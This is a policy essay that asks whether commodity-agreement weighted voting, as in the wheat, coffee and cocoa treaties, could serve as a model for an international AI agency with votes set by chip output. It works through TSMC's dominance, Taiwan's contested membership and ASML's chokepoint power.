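# Commodity-agreement voting and semiconductors: where the comparison fails

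## How commodity agreements share out votes, and why chips invite the comparison

An international commodity agreement is a treaty among states that export and import a raw material, made to manage its market or pool information about it. Governments have signed such treaties for wheat, coffee, tin, sugar, cocoa and olive oil. Most work through a council of member states, and in most councils a country's votes depend on how much of the commodity it trades. The exporting countries as a group usually hold as many votes as the importing countries, regardless of how many countries are in each group.

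Weighted voting, in which some members hold more votes than others, is older than these treaties. Zamora's legal study *Voting in International Economic Organizations* (1980) notes that the Central Commission for the Navigation of the Rhine, which dates from 1804, seems to have been the first international body to use it. The commission used it to choose its chief inspector.

The idea could also apply to an international agency for AI, which several researchers have proposed. Its votes could be weighted by each state's share of the chips made, or of the chips in use. The largest AI systems need thousands of specialised chips, so either share is a rough measure of a state's part in the industry. Whether the commodity agreements would be a sound model for such an agency depends partly on how the old formula worked and partly on why states accepted it.

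### The 1949 wheat agreement

Most later commodity bodies modelled their voting on the International Wheat Agreement of 1949, according to *Lit review of some international organisations*, a survey by Forethought, a research group that studies how governments might develop advanced AI together. The treaty aimed to secure supplies for importers and markets for exporters at "equitable and stable prices". Its full text is in Australia's *International Wheat Agreement Act 1949*, the statute by which Australia joined.

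The formula started from guaranteed quantities, the amounts of wheat that countries promised to buy or sell. Five exporting countries undertook to sell 12.418 million metric tons a year for four years, and thirty-seven importing countries undertook to buy the same amount. The International Wheat Council, the treaty's governing body, could require an importer to buy up to its guaranteed quantity at the floor price, or an exporter to sell up to its guaranteed quantity at the ceiling price. In the first year the floor was 1.50 Canadian dollars a bushel and the ceiling was 1.80.

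Exporters and importers each held 1,000 votes as a group, divided among the exporters in proportion to their guaranteed sales and among the importers in proportion to their guaranteed purchases. Every member had at least one vote, and there were no fractional votes. If all the listed countries had joined, Canada, which guaranteed 5.527 million of the exporters' 12.418 million tons, would have held about 445 of the exporters' votes, the United States 368, Australia 175, France 7 and Uruguay 4. Among the importers, Britain would have held about 388, Italy 89 and India 84. Liberia, which promised to buy 1,000 tons, would have had the minimum of one.

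So members with more votes had larger obligations to trade. They also paid more, because each member's contribution to the budget was proportionate to its votes, and a country that fell a year behind with its payments lost its votes until it paid. The Council had to redistribute the votes whenever the guaranteed quantities changed. States outside the treaty had no obligations under it and no votes, even when they were important to the market. A November 1949 report in Papers Past, New Zealand's online archive of newspapers and official papers, warned that Argentina and Russia, two major exporters, had stayed out and might sell their surpluses at prices unrelated to the agreement.

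The Havana Charter of 1948, which was to have founded an International Trade Organization, prescribed the even split between the groups for all agreements that controlled a commodity, not only wheat. Under its text, also in Papers Past, countries mainly interested in importing were to have as many votes in total on matters of substance as countries mainly interested in exporting. A country that fitted neither description was to have "an appropriate voice" within the two classes, but the clause gave no method for working that out.

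Equal totals gave less protection than they seem to, because the wheat treaty pooled the two groups' votes for ordinary decisions and required only a simple majority of those cast. On the figures above, Canada, the United States and Britain would have held about 1,200 of the 2,000 votes, enough to carry an ordinary decision by themselves. More serious matters, such as admitting a new member or cutting some importers' guaranteed purchases to help a country in critical need, required two-thirds of the votes in each group. Each of the three countries would have had a veto over these, since each held more than a third of its group's votes.

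### Basic votes, the cap and the distributed majority

Later agreements kept the two blocs of 1,000 votes but changed the rules within them. The 1962 coffee agreement includes most of these changes. Bilder's *The International Coffee Agreement* sets out its rules. Bilder, a State Department lawyer, chaired the legal and drafting group at the negotiating conference.

Each member received five basic votes regardless of its trade, which gave the smallest countries slightly more than a token vote. Basic votes could not total more than 150 in either group, so at least 850 depended on trade. Exporters shared these according to their export quotas, and importers according to their imports over the previous three years. No member could hold more than 400 votes. This cap was obviously aimed at the United States, which bought half of the world's coffee imports. Brazil, the largest producer, was due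 about 380 votes, so the cap did not affect it.

The coffee agreement also replaced the pooled majority with a distributed majority. A proposal had to win separate majorities of the votes cast by exporters and by importers. Quotas, enforcement, waivers and amendments generally required two-thirds in each group.

Suppose four countries export a commodity. A accounts for half of their exports, B for 30 per cent, and C and D for 10 per cent each. Each country gets 5 basic votes, which uses 20 of the 1,000, and the other 980 are divided in proportion to exports. A therefore starts with 495 votes, 490 of them from its trade share. The cap reduces A's total to 400, and the other three countries share the 95 votes it loses in proportion to their exports.

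| Exporter | Share of exports | Votes before the cap | Votes after the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 495 | 400 |
| B | 30% | 299 | 356 |
| C | 10% | 103 | 122 |
| D | 10% | 103 | 122 |

The other side has four importers. P buys 40 per cent of the total and has 397 votes, while Q, R and S buy 20 per cent each and have 201 votes each. The council considers a cut in export quotas, which needs two-thirds of the votes in each group. A and B vote for it, and their 756 votes are enough among the exporters. Q, R and S also vote for it, but their 603 votes fall short of the 667 needed among the importers. The cut fails because P opposes it, even though its supporters hold 1,359 of the 2,000 votes.

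The negotiators of the coffee agreement foresaw this case. Bilder describes a special procedure under which at least two members of a group had to vote against a proposal to block it, so P would lose. The procedure was meant to deny the United States and Brazil a veto over decisions that needed a two-thirds majority.

Other treaties reached a similar result through the cap itself. The *Grains Trade Convention, 1995* (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 2019), the present successor to the wheat agreement, limits each member to 333 votes in its group. This is just under a third, so no country can block a two-thirds decision alone if every member votes. The cap does not apply when contributions are calculated, and the convention's annex assigned the European Community 443 votes for that purpose, though it could cast no more than 333. The council decides which members count as exporters and which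 as importers, taking into account their trade and their own views, and a member can ask to change sides.

The cocoa rules are close to those for coffee. *Preparation of a successor agreement to the International Cocoa Agreement, 2001* (2010), a set of draft articles from UNCTAD, the United Nations' trade and development body, gives each exporter five basic votes and each importer a minimum of five, and caps each member's votes at 400. But members are to seek consensus first and vote only if they cannot reach it. If three or fewer members on one side cause a proposal to fail, the council votes on it again within 48 hours. The two-group design is common, but some later agreements, such as the one for sugar, put all members on a single list.

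### What the councils decided, and why weighting suited them

Bilder sorted the commodity agreements of the early 1960s into three types. Coffee and sugar had export quotas, which supported the price by limiting how much each exporter could sell abroad. Wheat had a multilateral contract, in which countries promised to buy and sell within a price range. Tin had a buffer stock, a reserve whose managers bought tin when the price fell to an agreed floor and sold it when the price rose to an agreed ceiling.

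The councils therefore made decisions about quantities, prices and money. Each year the Coffee Council estimated how much coffee the world would import and set every exporter's quota at the same percentage of a base figure in the treaty; for 1962–63 the treaty fixed that percentage at 99. The council also divided the year's quota into quarters, approved the budget, set production goals and a policy on stocks, excused members from obligations that caused them serious hardship, and could suspend or expel a member that broke the rules. These decisions were binding and affected large sums of money. A one-cent fall in the price of coffee cost Latin America about 45 million dollars a year in foreign exchange. Some of the surviving bodies do much less. The grains convention has no quotas or price range, and its council mostly gathers market information and gives members a place to consult.

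States accepted unequal votes in these bodies, though they insisted on equality in so many others. Zamora's explanation, as summarised in Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), is that commodity bodies had narrow functions and an easily defined measure for weighting votes, namely exports and imports. Forethought calls its review a rough note and says much of the information came from conversations with language models, so the review is weak evidence on its own. However, Zamora's own footnotes also support this explanation. One cites the political scientists Plano and Riggs, who found weighted voting most common where a single measurable quantity could set the weights and bore directly on the organisation's main function.

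Both halves of that condition matter. Coffee exports are easy to measure, and they are also what a coffee quota restricts. For some goods, members first had to agree on a conversion. The wheat treaty counted 72 tons of flour as 100 tons of grain, and the cocoa rules convert cocoa products into an equivalent weight of beans. After that, members could rely on published statistics. The cocoa articles specify that the council takes its three-year averages from the organisation's quarterly bulletin.

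The formula also had to suit countries that were free to stay out. Zamora recounts that in 1966 developing countries used their majority in the United Nations General Assembly to create a capital development fund under their own control. The fund failed, in part because richer countries disliked the voting structure and withheld their money. Weighted votes avoid that outcome by giving the states with most to contribute a reason to join. The equal split in commodity agreements also helped poor countries, since they made up nearly all the coffee exporters, who together held half the votes. This may be why some developing countries, as Forethought reports, kept supporting weighted voting in commodity agreements during the 1960s and 1970s while others campaigned against it elsewhere. A producers' cartel such as OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting countries, gives buyers no votes.

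But weighting gave a few large producers or consumers "substantial veto power", as Zamora observed in a passage that Forethought's *Lit review of some international organisations* quotes. The cap and the two-member rule reduced that power, but two large importers could still stop a quota that everyone else wanted. In practice, many weighted bodies seldom had such disputes. Zamora found that organisations with weighted votes worked with the most consensus, which Forethought's summary attributes partly to their objective criteria for decisions and their well-defined functions, which did not threaten individual members. If that is right, these bodies ran smoothly as much because states gave them limited tasks as because of how their votes were weighted.

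### The appeal of the comparison with chips

Many kinds of company help make an AI chip and put it to use. Design companies, most of the leading ones American, draw up the circuits. Equipment makers supply the machines that etch and print them, including those for EUV lithography, which prints the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. Materials firms, many of them Japanese, provide silicon wafers and specialised chemicals. A foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others, then makes the processor. For leading-edge chips, which need the most advanced processes, the foundry is usually TSMC of Taiwan. Other firms, mainly in South Korea, make the fast memory that sits beside the processor, and packaging plants join the two into one unit. Data-centre operators install these units by the thousand to provide compute, the computing capacity on which companies train and run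 AI models.

Compute looks more like a commodity than any other ingredient of AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) contrasts it with data, algorithms and trained models, which people can easily copy and share. Chips are physical objects, so a supplier can refuse them to a buyer. Large collections of them are hard to hide because they fill big buildings and use a lot of electricity. Officials can measure and report computing power in standard units. Sastry and colleagues also discuss an international registry of AI chips, which could do for an AI agency roughly what the quarterly bulletin does for the Cocoa Council. The agency would have to choose which stage of the chain to count as production, but the negotiators of the wheat and cocoa treaties also had conversion problems and solved them by agreement.

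The argument for weighting votes by stake also applies to chips. According to an editor's note to Gold's *Developments in the Law and Institutions of International Economic Relations*, a country's voting weight in the monetary, financial and commodity bodies founded after the Second World War depended largely on its stake in the assets at issue. A state that makes or houses a large share of the world's AI chips would bear much of the burden of any limit on them, and could make the limit ineffective by refusing to join. Votes by chip share would give that state a reason to take part. The equal split would reserve half the votes for countries that buy chips and make few or none, and a cap would stop the largest member in either group from deciding alone. Shares based on a moving average of trade would adjust as the industry changed, so members would not have to renegotiate them each time a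 country built a factory.

That is a reasonable case, and the commodity treaties show that states have accepted each part of it before. But chips differ from wheat and coffee in four ways that matter for the votes. A few firms dominate production of the most advanced chips, whereas a great many farms grow coffee and wheat. Chip-producing and chip-consuming states do not form separate groups. Governments place chips under export controls, which are national rules that ban certain sales abroad or require a licence for them, usually for security reasons. And the agency's purpose would be to restrain the capability of AI systems, whereas the classic commodity agreements were meant to steady a price.

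## TSMC and Taiwan: one dominant producer without a secure seat

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is a foundry, which means it makes chips that other companies design. Morris Chang, a former Texas Instruments engineer, founded it in 1987. Customers, which now include Apple and Nvidia, trusted TSMC with their designs because it sold no chips of its own and so did not compete with them. If an AI agency gave producing countries votes in proportion to their output of advanced chips, TSMC alone could bring Taiwan most of the votes. But Taiwan has no seat in the United Nations and belongs to few of the bodies in which governments negotiate treaties.

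### What the market shares measure

TSMC earned 75 per cent of the world's pure-play foundry revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights*. Pure-play foundry revenue is roughly what customers pay for contract chipmaking, for both old and new types of chip. Samsung of South Korea had 6.4 per cent and SMIC, China's largest foundry, about 5 per cent. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) has similar figures for the previous quarter: 72.5 per cent for TSMC, 5.9 for Samsung and 5.4 for SMIC. TSMC's lead is growing, with its share up from 64.4 per cent in 2024 to 69.9 per cent in 2025, according to the TrendForce data in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC rides AI wave to net nearly 70% of global foundry market* (2026).

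Intel is not among the leaders on either list because it mostly makes processors of its own design. Counterpoint Research's *Global Foundry 2.0 Revenue Rises 23% YoY in Q1 2026* (2026) uses a broader measure that includes companies making their own non-memory chips, as well as packaging, testing and photomask firms. On that measure, TSMC had a 35 per cent share in the first quarter of 2025 and Intel came second, according to Wccftech's *TSMC’s 35% Market Share Makes It World’s Biggest Chipmaker*. TSMC's share of the industry is therefore about a third or about three-quarters, depending on which companies are counted.

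None of these figures isolates the most advanced chips, which matter most for AI. *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry* (Klingler-Vidra, 2026) reports that TSMC makes more than 90 per cent of these chips, a figure that *Three Misconceptions About the $402B Semiconductor Foundry Industry* (Cambou, 2026) notes is widely cited. It is less exact than the revenue shares because Klingler-Vidra does not say which manufacturing processes count as the most advanced. The industry names each generation of process in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer ones. According to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), Intel and Samsung both had 2-nanometre products on the market in the first quarter of 2026, while the first product with a 2-nanometre TSMC chip was not due until the third. TSMC leads in volume, but for a short time in 2026 it was not first with the newest generation.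 Yole Group's *Capacity geography and the rise of advanced nodes in the semiconductor industry* counts only TSMC, Samsung and Intel as active competitors in advanced logic chips, which perform calculations.

### The coffee formula with one dominant producer

Suppose the exporting group contains only the home countries of those three companies. Taiwan has 90 per cent of leading-edge output, and the other tenth is assumed to be 8 per cent for South Korea and 2 per cent for the United States. Leaving out basic votes, Taiwan holds 900 of the group's 1,000 votes and decides alone how the group votes, even where a decision needs two-thirds. Under a distributed majority, Taiwan could block any decision but could not pass one by itself, because the importing group must also agree.

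A cap of 400 votes, as in the 1962 coffee agreement, takes 500 votes from Taiwan. Dividing them between the other two countries in proportion to output raises South Korea to 480 and the United States to 120. South Korea is then 80 votes over the cap, and these go to the United States, the only country still under it. Taiwan and South Korea end up with 400 votes each and the United States with 200.

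Any two of the three now have a majority, so each has the same power over an ordinary decision, although one makes 45 times as much as another. The assumed split of the last tenth doesn't affect this, because with three members and a cap of 400, each must have at least 200 votes and any two at least 600. For decisions that need two-thirds, Taiwan and South Korea each have a veto and the United States has none. If one of the three left, the formula would stop working, since two members with a cap of 400 can hold only 800 of the 1,000 votes.

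A broader measure brings in more countries. TrendForce's ten largest foundries had combined revenue of 53.49 billion dollars in the second quarter of 2026. Four of them are Taiwanese, three are Chinese, and South Korea, the United States and Israel have one each. Sorting their revenue by home country gives these votes, again without basic votes:

| Home country | Share of revenue | Votes before the cap | Votes after the cap |
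|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 80.9% | 809 | 400 |
| China | 8.8% | 88 | 277 |
| South Korea | 6.1% | 61 | 191 |
| United States | 3.3% | 33 | 105 |
| Israel | 0.9% | 9 | 27 |

Taiwan keeps an advantage under the cap because it has a majority with any one of China, South Korea and the United States, while those three can outvote it only if they all agree. The three have equal power despite their different vote totals, and Israel's 27 votes can never change the result of an ordinary decision. The cap is meant to stop Taiwan from dominating, but it would give the largest share of Taiwan's lost votes, 189, to China, which claims Taiwan's territory.

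The commodity agreements also had large producers. Brazil was due more than a third of the coffee exporters' votes, and Canada more than two-fifths of the wheat exporters'. But the largest chip producer has a larger share, and the cap works badly at that size. When the coffee negotiators capped the United States, it lost about a fifth of its votes. The remaining importers had half of the trade, so each percentage point of their imports carried about 12 votes instead of 10. In the table above, the cap removes half of Taiwan's votes, and each percentage point of revenue earned outside Taiwan carries 31 votes. At the leading edge, each point earned outside Taiwan carries an average of 60 votes, while each of Taiwan's points carries fewer than five.

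A defender of the commodity model could propose counting more kinds of chip. That would make the votes easier to distribute, but they would no longer reflect what the agency was meant to control. Taiwan has only 23 per cent of foundry capacity across all generations, according to the Yole Group estimate in Silicon Semiconductor's *Semiconductor foundry landscape to transform by 2030*. That is a smaller share than Brazil had in coffee, and the cap would not affect it. But most of the added chips have little to do with advanced AI. China has more than ten times as much capacity for older logic chips as for advanced ones, and it would get votes for both.

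### A company's output and a country's votes

A coffee quota bound a government, which had to limit what its exporters sold. No single grower decided how much coffee Brazil sold, whereas TSMC decides how many leading-edge chips Taiwan makes, and for whom. In 2026 it converted older production lines to advanced chips and departed from its usual yearly pricing, according to Counterpoint Research. In *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, Chen (2026) reports that people in the supply chain heard a change in the company's October earnings call, with TSMC more and more openly asserting the bargaining power that its technology and scale give it.

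TSMC also has shareholders and plants outside Taiwan. Its depositary receipts, which represent ordinary shares, trade on the New York Stock Exchange, and its annual report for 2025 lists wholly owned subsidiaries in North America, Europe and Japan. Taiwan's delegate to an AI agency would therefore cast votes derived from the output of a company whose interests might differ from the government's.

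Two episodes from 2026 show how closely Taiwan's government and TSMC are linked in bargaining with the United States. In January, as Focus Taiwan (2026) noted, several foreign media outlets reported that Taiwan had negotiated a cut in the basic American tariff on its goods, from 20 to 15 per cent, in exchange for TSMC expanding in the United States. If so, the government obtained a concession by offering the company's investment. In July, President Trump claimed that TSMC was doubling its plants in Arizona. *TSMC Taiwan Capacity Unrivaled by US* (2026) reports that Kung Ming-hsin, Taiwan's economic affairs minister, said he trusted C.C. Wei, the company's chairman, to handle future negotiations with the United States. The minister was content to let a company negotiate with a foreign government over where it would make chips. A council vote on where chips are made would matter much less if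 the company had already settled the question outside the council.

TSMC's private ownership is only partly a departure from the precedent. Most coffee growers and traders were private too, and governments bound by the treaty regulated them at home. One company with a few large plants is easier to supervise than a great many farms, and Taiwan could limit the company's advanced output through a single licence. The same method of enforcement would therefore work at least as well for TSMC's plants in Taiwan as it did for coffee. It would not cover the company's plants in Arizona, which operate under American law.

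### Counting by headquarters or by plant

One option is to follow the coffee agreement, which counted exports by country, whoever owned the plantation. The same rule for chips would give the votes for an Arizona plant to the United States, which can regulate it. OECD's *The chip landscape* also counts by plant location, and its figures show how much that changes the result.

In September 2025, plants in Taiwan could process 1.55 million wafers a month for advanced logic chips, which the OECD defines as those made with processes below 20 nanometres. Wafers are the silicon discs on which factories print chips, and the OECD converts its counts to one standard wafer size. Plants in the United States could process 0.84 million and plants in China 0.39 million. *The Chip Landscape* (Kotasthane, 2025) puts South Korea at about 0.39 million, using figures taken from the OECD's chart. If these four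 were the only members, Taiwan would have 489 votes before any cap.

TrendForce's own count by location put Taiwan at 68 per cent of advanced capacity in 2023, the United States at 12, South Korea at 11 and China at 8, as Semiconductor Digest reports. For 2030 it forecasts about 55 per cent for Taiwan and 28 per cent for the United States, according to SemiMedia's *Global chip capacity shifts as U.S. advanced node share seen reaching 28%* (2025). The table converts each count into votes before the cap.

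| What earns votes | Source | Taiwan | United States | All others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry revenue by headquarters, second quarter of 2026 | TrendForce | 809 | 33 | 158 |
| Advanced capacity by plant, 2023 | Semiconductor Digest | 680 | 120 | 200 |
| Advanced logic capacity by plant, September 2025 | OECD | 489 | 265 | 246 |
| The same, with all planned plants | OECD | 423 | 305 | 272 |
| Advanced capacity by plant, 2030 forecast | SemiMedia | 550 | 280 | 170 |

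The rows measure different things, so location does not explain all the differences between them. The OECD includes plants that serve only their owners, such as many of Intel's, which raises the American share. Its 20-nanometre limit also includes several generations that are no longer leading-edge. Van Gerven's *Taiwan continues to dominate the leading edge* reports an older TrendForce forecast for 2027 that allows a cleaner comparison. In that forecast, the United States has 17 per cent of advanced capacity, and TSMC and Samsung own over half of that share. The United States would have 170 votes if capacity were counted by plant location but fewer than 85 if it were counted by company headquarters, with the rest of the 170 going to Taiwan and South Korea.

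This gap will widen as TSMC builds abroad. The company committed 65 billion dollars to Arizona and added 100 billion in March 2025. It has since promised another 100 billion, according to Digital Journal's *Taiwan chipmaker TSMC to invest another $100bn in Arizona fabs* (2026). The OECD collected its data before that last promise, so the 305 votes for the United States may be too low. Japan was outside the five largest locations for advanced logic in 2025 but would be fifth once the planned plants open. TSMC is expanding there too, at Kumamoto, and a count by headquarters would credit that output to Taiwan. Trump has said the United States could capture half of the world chip market. Kung disagrees, citing the 16 plants TSMC plans in Taiwan.

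Counting by plant is the best answer a defender of the comparison has to the objection about concentration. With planned plants included, Taiwan would have 423 votes, slightly fewer than Canada would have had among the wheat exporters, and the United States would have 305. The cap would take only 23 votes from Taiwan and would work much as it did for coffee.

The reply also has drawbacks. An average advanced-logic plant processes 72,000 wafers a month, which would be worth about 22 votes on the 2025 figures. By choosing Arizona over Taiwan for such a plant, TSMC's board would also be choosing which government got those votes. Governments that already subsidise chip plants for jobs and security would have one more reason to do so. A plant's location is also a poor guide to who can keep it running. TSMC has flown thousands of workers from Taiwan to Arizona to train local staff, according to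 Klingler-Vidra. Every plant that makes the finest chips also needs machines from the Dutch company ASML, and no count of chips includes those machines.

The statistics on chip capacity are also weak. The Cocoa Council can take its averages from a bulletin of trade figures, but the OECD builds its database from commercial surveys and desk research. It says its shares by chip type are rough indicators. Kotasthane notes the OECD's warning that China's capacity is probably higher than estimated, because Chinese companies have little incentive to disclose it. Members of a chip agency would therefore be arguing over votes using figures that one of the largest members had reason to hide.

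### Whether Taiwan could take its seat

All these counts assume that Taiwan is a member. The United Nations gave China's seat to the government in Beijing in 1971, and Taiwan has been outside it since. Taiwan kept China's seats in the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank until 1980, but it now belongs to none of the UN's specialised agencies. Most countries do not recognise it as a state. UNCTAD, which prepared the draft rules for cocoa, is a UN body, and an AI agency set up in the same way would exclude Taiwan, the largest producer of the chips it governed.

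Without Taiwan, the formula could still allocate the exporters' votes. On the OECD's 2025 figures, the United States would have 519 and China and South Korea about 241 each, or 400, 300 and 300 after the cap. But the agency would have no authority over nearly half of the four countries' advanced capacity, or over most of the chips that train the strongest AI models. Argentina and Russia were outside the 1949 wheat agreement, but neither was the main supplier. If the agency counted only leading-edge capacity, South Korea and the United States would be the only exporting members, and the cap could not work because two members with at most 400 votes each could not hold all 1,000.

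A treaty on chips could get round the problem of statehood by copying the World Trade Organization, which admits states and also any "separate customs territory" with full control over its foreign trade. Taiwan joined on those terms in January 2002, as the Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu. It has the rights of a member, and nobody had to recognise it as a country. Weighted votes would not be an obstacle in themselves either. Taiwan and China both belong to the Asian Development Bank, where votes depend largely on capital. Both also attend an annual meeting of governments and authorities on semiconductors, where Taiwan uses the name Chinese Taipei.

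China accepted these arrangements on conditions. Trade negotiators agreed in 1992 to deal with China's application before Taiwan's, and China joined the WTO three weeks before Taiwan. China joined the development bank in 1986, after the bank had agreed to call Taiwan "Taipei, China". It has been less accommodating where Taiwan needed a yearly invitation. Taiwan attended the World Health Organization's assembly as an observer from 2009 to 2016, while relations with Beijing were fairly good. The invitations stopped after Taiwan elected a president whom Beijing distrusted. A chip agency's treaty would therefore need to give Taiwan a seat directly, without an annual decision that China could block.

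Even then, Beijing would have stronger grounds for refusing than it had over trade. The customs-territory clause rests on a government's control of its own commerce, but an agency that limited the power of AI systems would also be deciding questions of military strength, which China could argue only states should settle. China would also have to accept a council in which Taiwan outvoted it by 489 to 123, on the OECD's figures. In the WTO, members decide by consensus, so Taiwan's seat has never given it more formal weight than China. China would more likely demand that Taiwan's output count as its own, which would give Beijing 612 votes before the cap. Taiwan and the United States would almost certainly reject that. The cap would limit Taiwan to 400 votes, making its seat a little easier for China to accept, but Taiwan would still have more than twice as many votes as China.

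Excluding China would not make Taiwan's seat secure either. Pax Silica is an American-led group of allied countries concerned with AI supply chains. Taiwan took part in its June 2026 summit in Washington without having signed the group's declaration, according to TechNews' *台出席矽盛世峰會，美國務院：台灣是 AI 革命要角* (2026), even though the State Department told reporters that Taiwan's advanced manufacturing was crucial to the AI revolution.

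Taiwan could instead stay outside the agency and follow its limits voluntarily, through its own export licences. That would spare the other members a quarrel with Beijing, but it would break the link between votes and obligations on which the commodity agreements relied, because Taiwan would have the largest obligation of any producer and no votes. Taiwan would also be risking its security as well as its revenue. Tsai Ing-wen, then Taiwan's president, argued in 2021 that the world's dependence on its chips helps to protect the island from invasion, because other countries could not tolerate the disruption. A government that believes this has good reason to refuse limits on its chip output that it had no part in setting.

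## ASML and the MATCH Act: power from a machine, not from chip output

Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. TSMC, Samsung and Intel all buy them. The Netherlands makes few leading-edge chips, and none of the ten largest foundries is Dutch, so allocating votes by chip output would give it little more than the five basic votes that every member had under the coffee agreement. A council might class it as an importer. But by refusing to license ASML's exports, the Dutch government could in time stop production in countries with hundreds of votes.

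The United States doesn't make these machines, but it claims authority over them too. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress in December 2026, would press the Dutch and Japanese governments to copy American restrictions on sales to China. If they did not, the United States would apply the restrictions directly to their companies.

### What ASML makes

A lithography machine works a little like a slide projector. It shines light onto a mask, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of a chip, and its optics shrink the image onto a silicon wafer coated with light-sensitive resist. Other machines develop the resist, etch the pattern into the wafer and lay down new material, and the factory repeats the cycle for dozens of layers. Shorter wavelengths print finer lines. The best DUV machines use a wavelength of 193 nanometres, and EUV machines use 13.5.

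Factories can also print fine lines with DUV machines by splitting one layer's pattern over several exposures, a technique called multi-patterning. Each extra exposure takes time and must line up exactly with the last, so costs rise and more chips fail. According to Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, China's SMIC reportedly used DUV machines to develop the 7-nanometre chips in Huawei's phones. Mass-producing the most advanced logic chips, however, requires EUV. Each EUV machine is about the size of a bus, and the generation Lin describes cost 150 million dollars.

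Several other stages of chipmaking have almost as few suppliers. The shares below are Lin's and date from around 2021.

| Tool or input | Main suppliers | Share of world market |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% |
| DUV immersion lithography machines | ASML; Nikon (Japan) | 91%; 9% |
| Machines that coat wafers with resist | Screen and Tokyo Electron (Japan) | 96% |
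| Chip-design software | American companies | 96% |
| Electrochemical coating tools | Applied Materials and Lam Research (United States) | 100% |
| Wafer bonding and aligning tools | EV Group (Austria) | 83% |

A large market share doesn't always make a chokepoint. Japan has 88 per cent of the market for wafer handlers, but these are fairly simple machines and five other countries make them too. A supplier's power depends on how long customers would need to find or build a replacement, and nobody has yet managed either for EUV machines. ASML also depends on its own suppliers. Zeiss of Germany dominates the precision optics that lithography needs, as *MATCHing Policy to Strategy* (2026) notes. This commentary, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, supports the MATCH Act.

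### Why chokepoints do not add up to 1,000 votes

An exporter with 30 per cent of the world's coffee can take at most 30 per cent off the market by withdrawing. If nobody replaces the missing supply, the losses that each exporter could cause add up to 100 per cent. A treaty can therefore divide 1,000 votes among the exporters so that each one's votes roughly match the damage it could do.

When production runs in successive stages, a company's share of revenue doesn't show how much output it can stop. Suppose an AI chip needs a designer, a foundry and a maker of lithography machines, and nobody can replace any of the three. Of every 100 dollars that customers pay, the designer keeps 60, the foundry 30 and the machine maker 10. If any one of them withdraws, output falls to zero, so each can cause a loss of 100 per cent, and the three losses add up to 300 per cent. If votes were proportional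 to revenue, the machine maker would have 100 of 1,000 votes and the designer 600, although either could stop production.

The Shapley value, a standard measure of bargaining power that the American mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, gives a different answer. If the three parties join the business one at a time, each gets credit for the output it adds when it joins. A party's Shapley value is its average credit over every possible order of joining. Three parties can join in six orders. In every order, the first two produce nothing, and the third completes the chain and gets all the credit. Each party comes third in two of the six orders, so each has a value of one third, regardless of its revenue.

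| Party | Share of revenue | Output lost if it withdraws | Votes by revenue | Votes by Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | 60% | 100% | 600 | 333⅓ |
| Foundry | 30% | 100% | 300 | 333⅓ |
| Machine maker | 10% | 100% | 100 | 333⅓ |
| Total | 100% | 300% | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Shapley values always add up to the total, so a treaty could use them to set votes. But the results would depend on judgements that the council could not settle from a trade bulletin. If the council counted the maker of the machine's optics as a separate stage, there would be four indispensable parties with 250 votes each. The machine maker would then have 83 fewer votes, although it could still stop production just as before.

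A competitor would change the votes even more. With two equally good machine makers, each would have a Shapley value of one twelfth, or 83 votes, and the designer and the foundry would have 417 each. The original machine maker would lose three-quarters of its votes as soon as its rival had a working product, even if it had not yet lost an order, a shift that coffee voting never had to accommodate.

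Even if everyone agreed on the figures, a third of the votes would be a poor measure of the power to stop production. Any two of the three parties could outvote the third in the council, but the third could still shut the chain down.

### How long the machines keep running

The example assumes that production stops as soon as the machine maker withdraws, but factories would keep using the machines they already had. Let *d* be the share of output that the chain loses over the relevant period when the machine maker stops supplying and servicing machines. The machine maker's Shapley value is then *d*/3, because it still comes last in two of the six orders but now adds only *d* by joining. It would deserve 33 votes if a six-month refusal cut output by a tenth, and 333 if a refusal lasting several years stopped all output. A foundry's refusal would take effect much faster, because its customers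 would stop receiving new chips within months.

Most estimates of how fast the losses would grow come from the debate over ASML's DUV machines in China. Without ASML's maintenance, the share of usable chips Chinese factories get from each wafer would start to fall within 12 to 18 months, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). IO+ also reports that the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion. FDD Action (2026), which campaigns for the bill, expects Huawei's existing machines to become obsolete within a few years if servicing ends.

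ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* notes that some experts expect the machines to be inoperable within a year, but argues that Chinese factories probably wouldn't stop suddenly. ASML and Tokyo Electron hire most of their service engineers in China, and those engineers could stay and work for someone else. Spare parts would be harder to replace. For instance, a DUV machine uses up its laser, and new ones usually come from ASML's subsidiary Cymer or from Gigaphoton of Japan. RSLaser, a Beijing company, might fill the gap. These forecasts are untested because ASML has never withdrawn its service from a whole country's factories.

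### From the 2023 arrangement to the defence bill

The United States began working with the Netherlands in 2018 to keep EUV machines out of China, and ASML has never shipped one there. The United States made its controls on chips and chipmaking equipment much stricter from October 2022. In 2023, according to CNAS, the United States, the Netherlands and Japan agreed to align their controls. The agreement had no council or votes, and TrendForce's *USMCA Enters Annual Review* explains that each country carries out its controls separately. The Dutch government began to restrict exports of some DUV machines in 2023.

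The American, Dutch and Japanese rules still differed. Washington barred American toolmakers such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA from servicing equipment in China's advanced factories, while the Dutch and Japanese governments let their companies continue. China has also imported hundreds of DUV immersion machines from the Netherlands, according to the Vandenberg Coalition's *MATCH Act Primer* (2026), a briefing by supporters of the bill.

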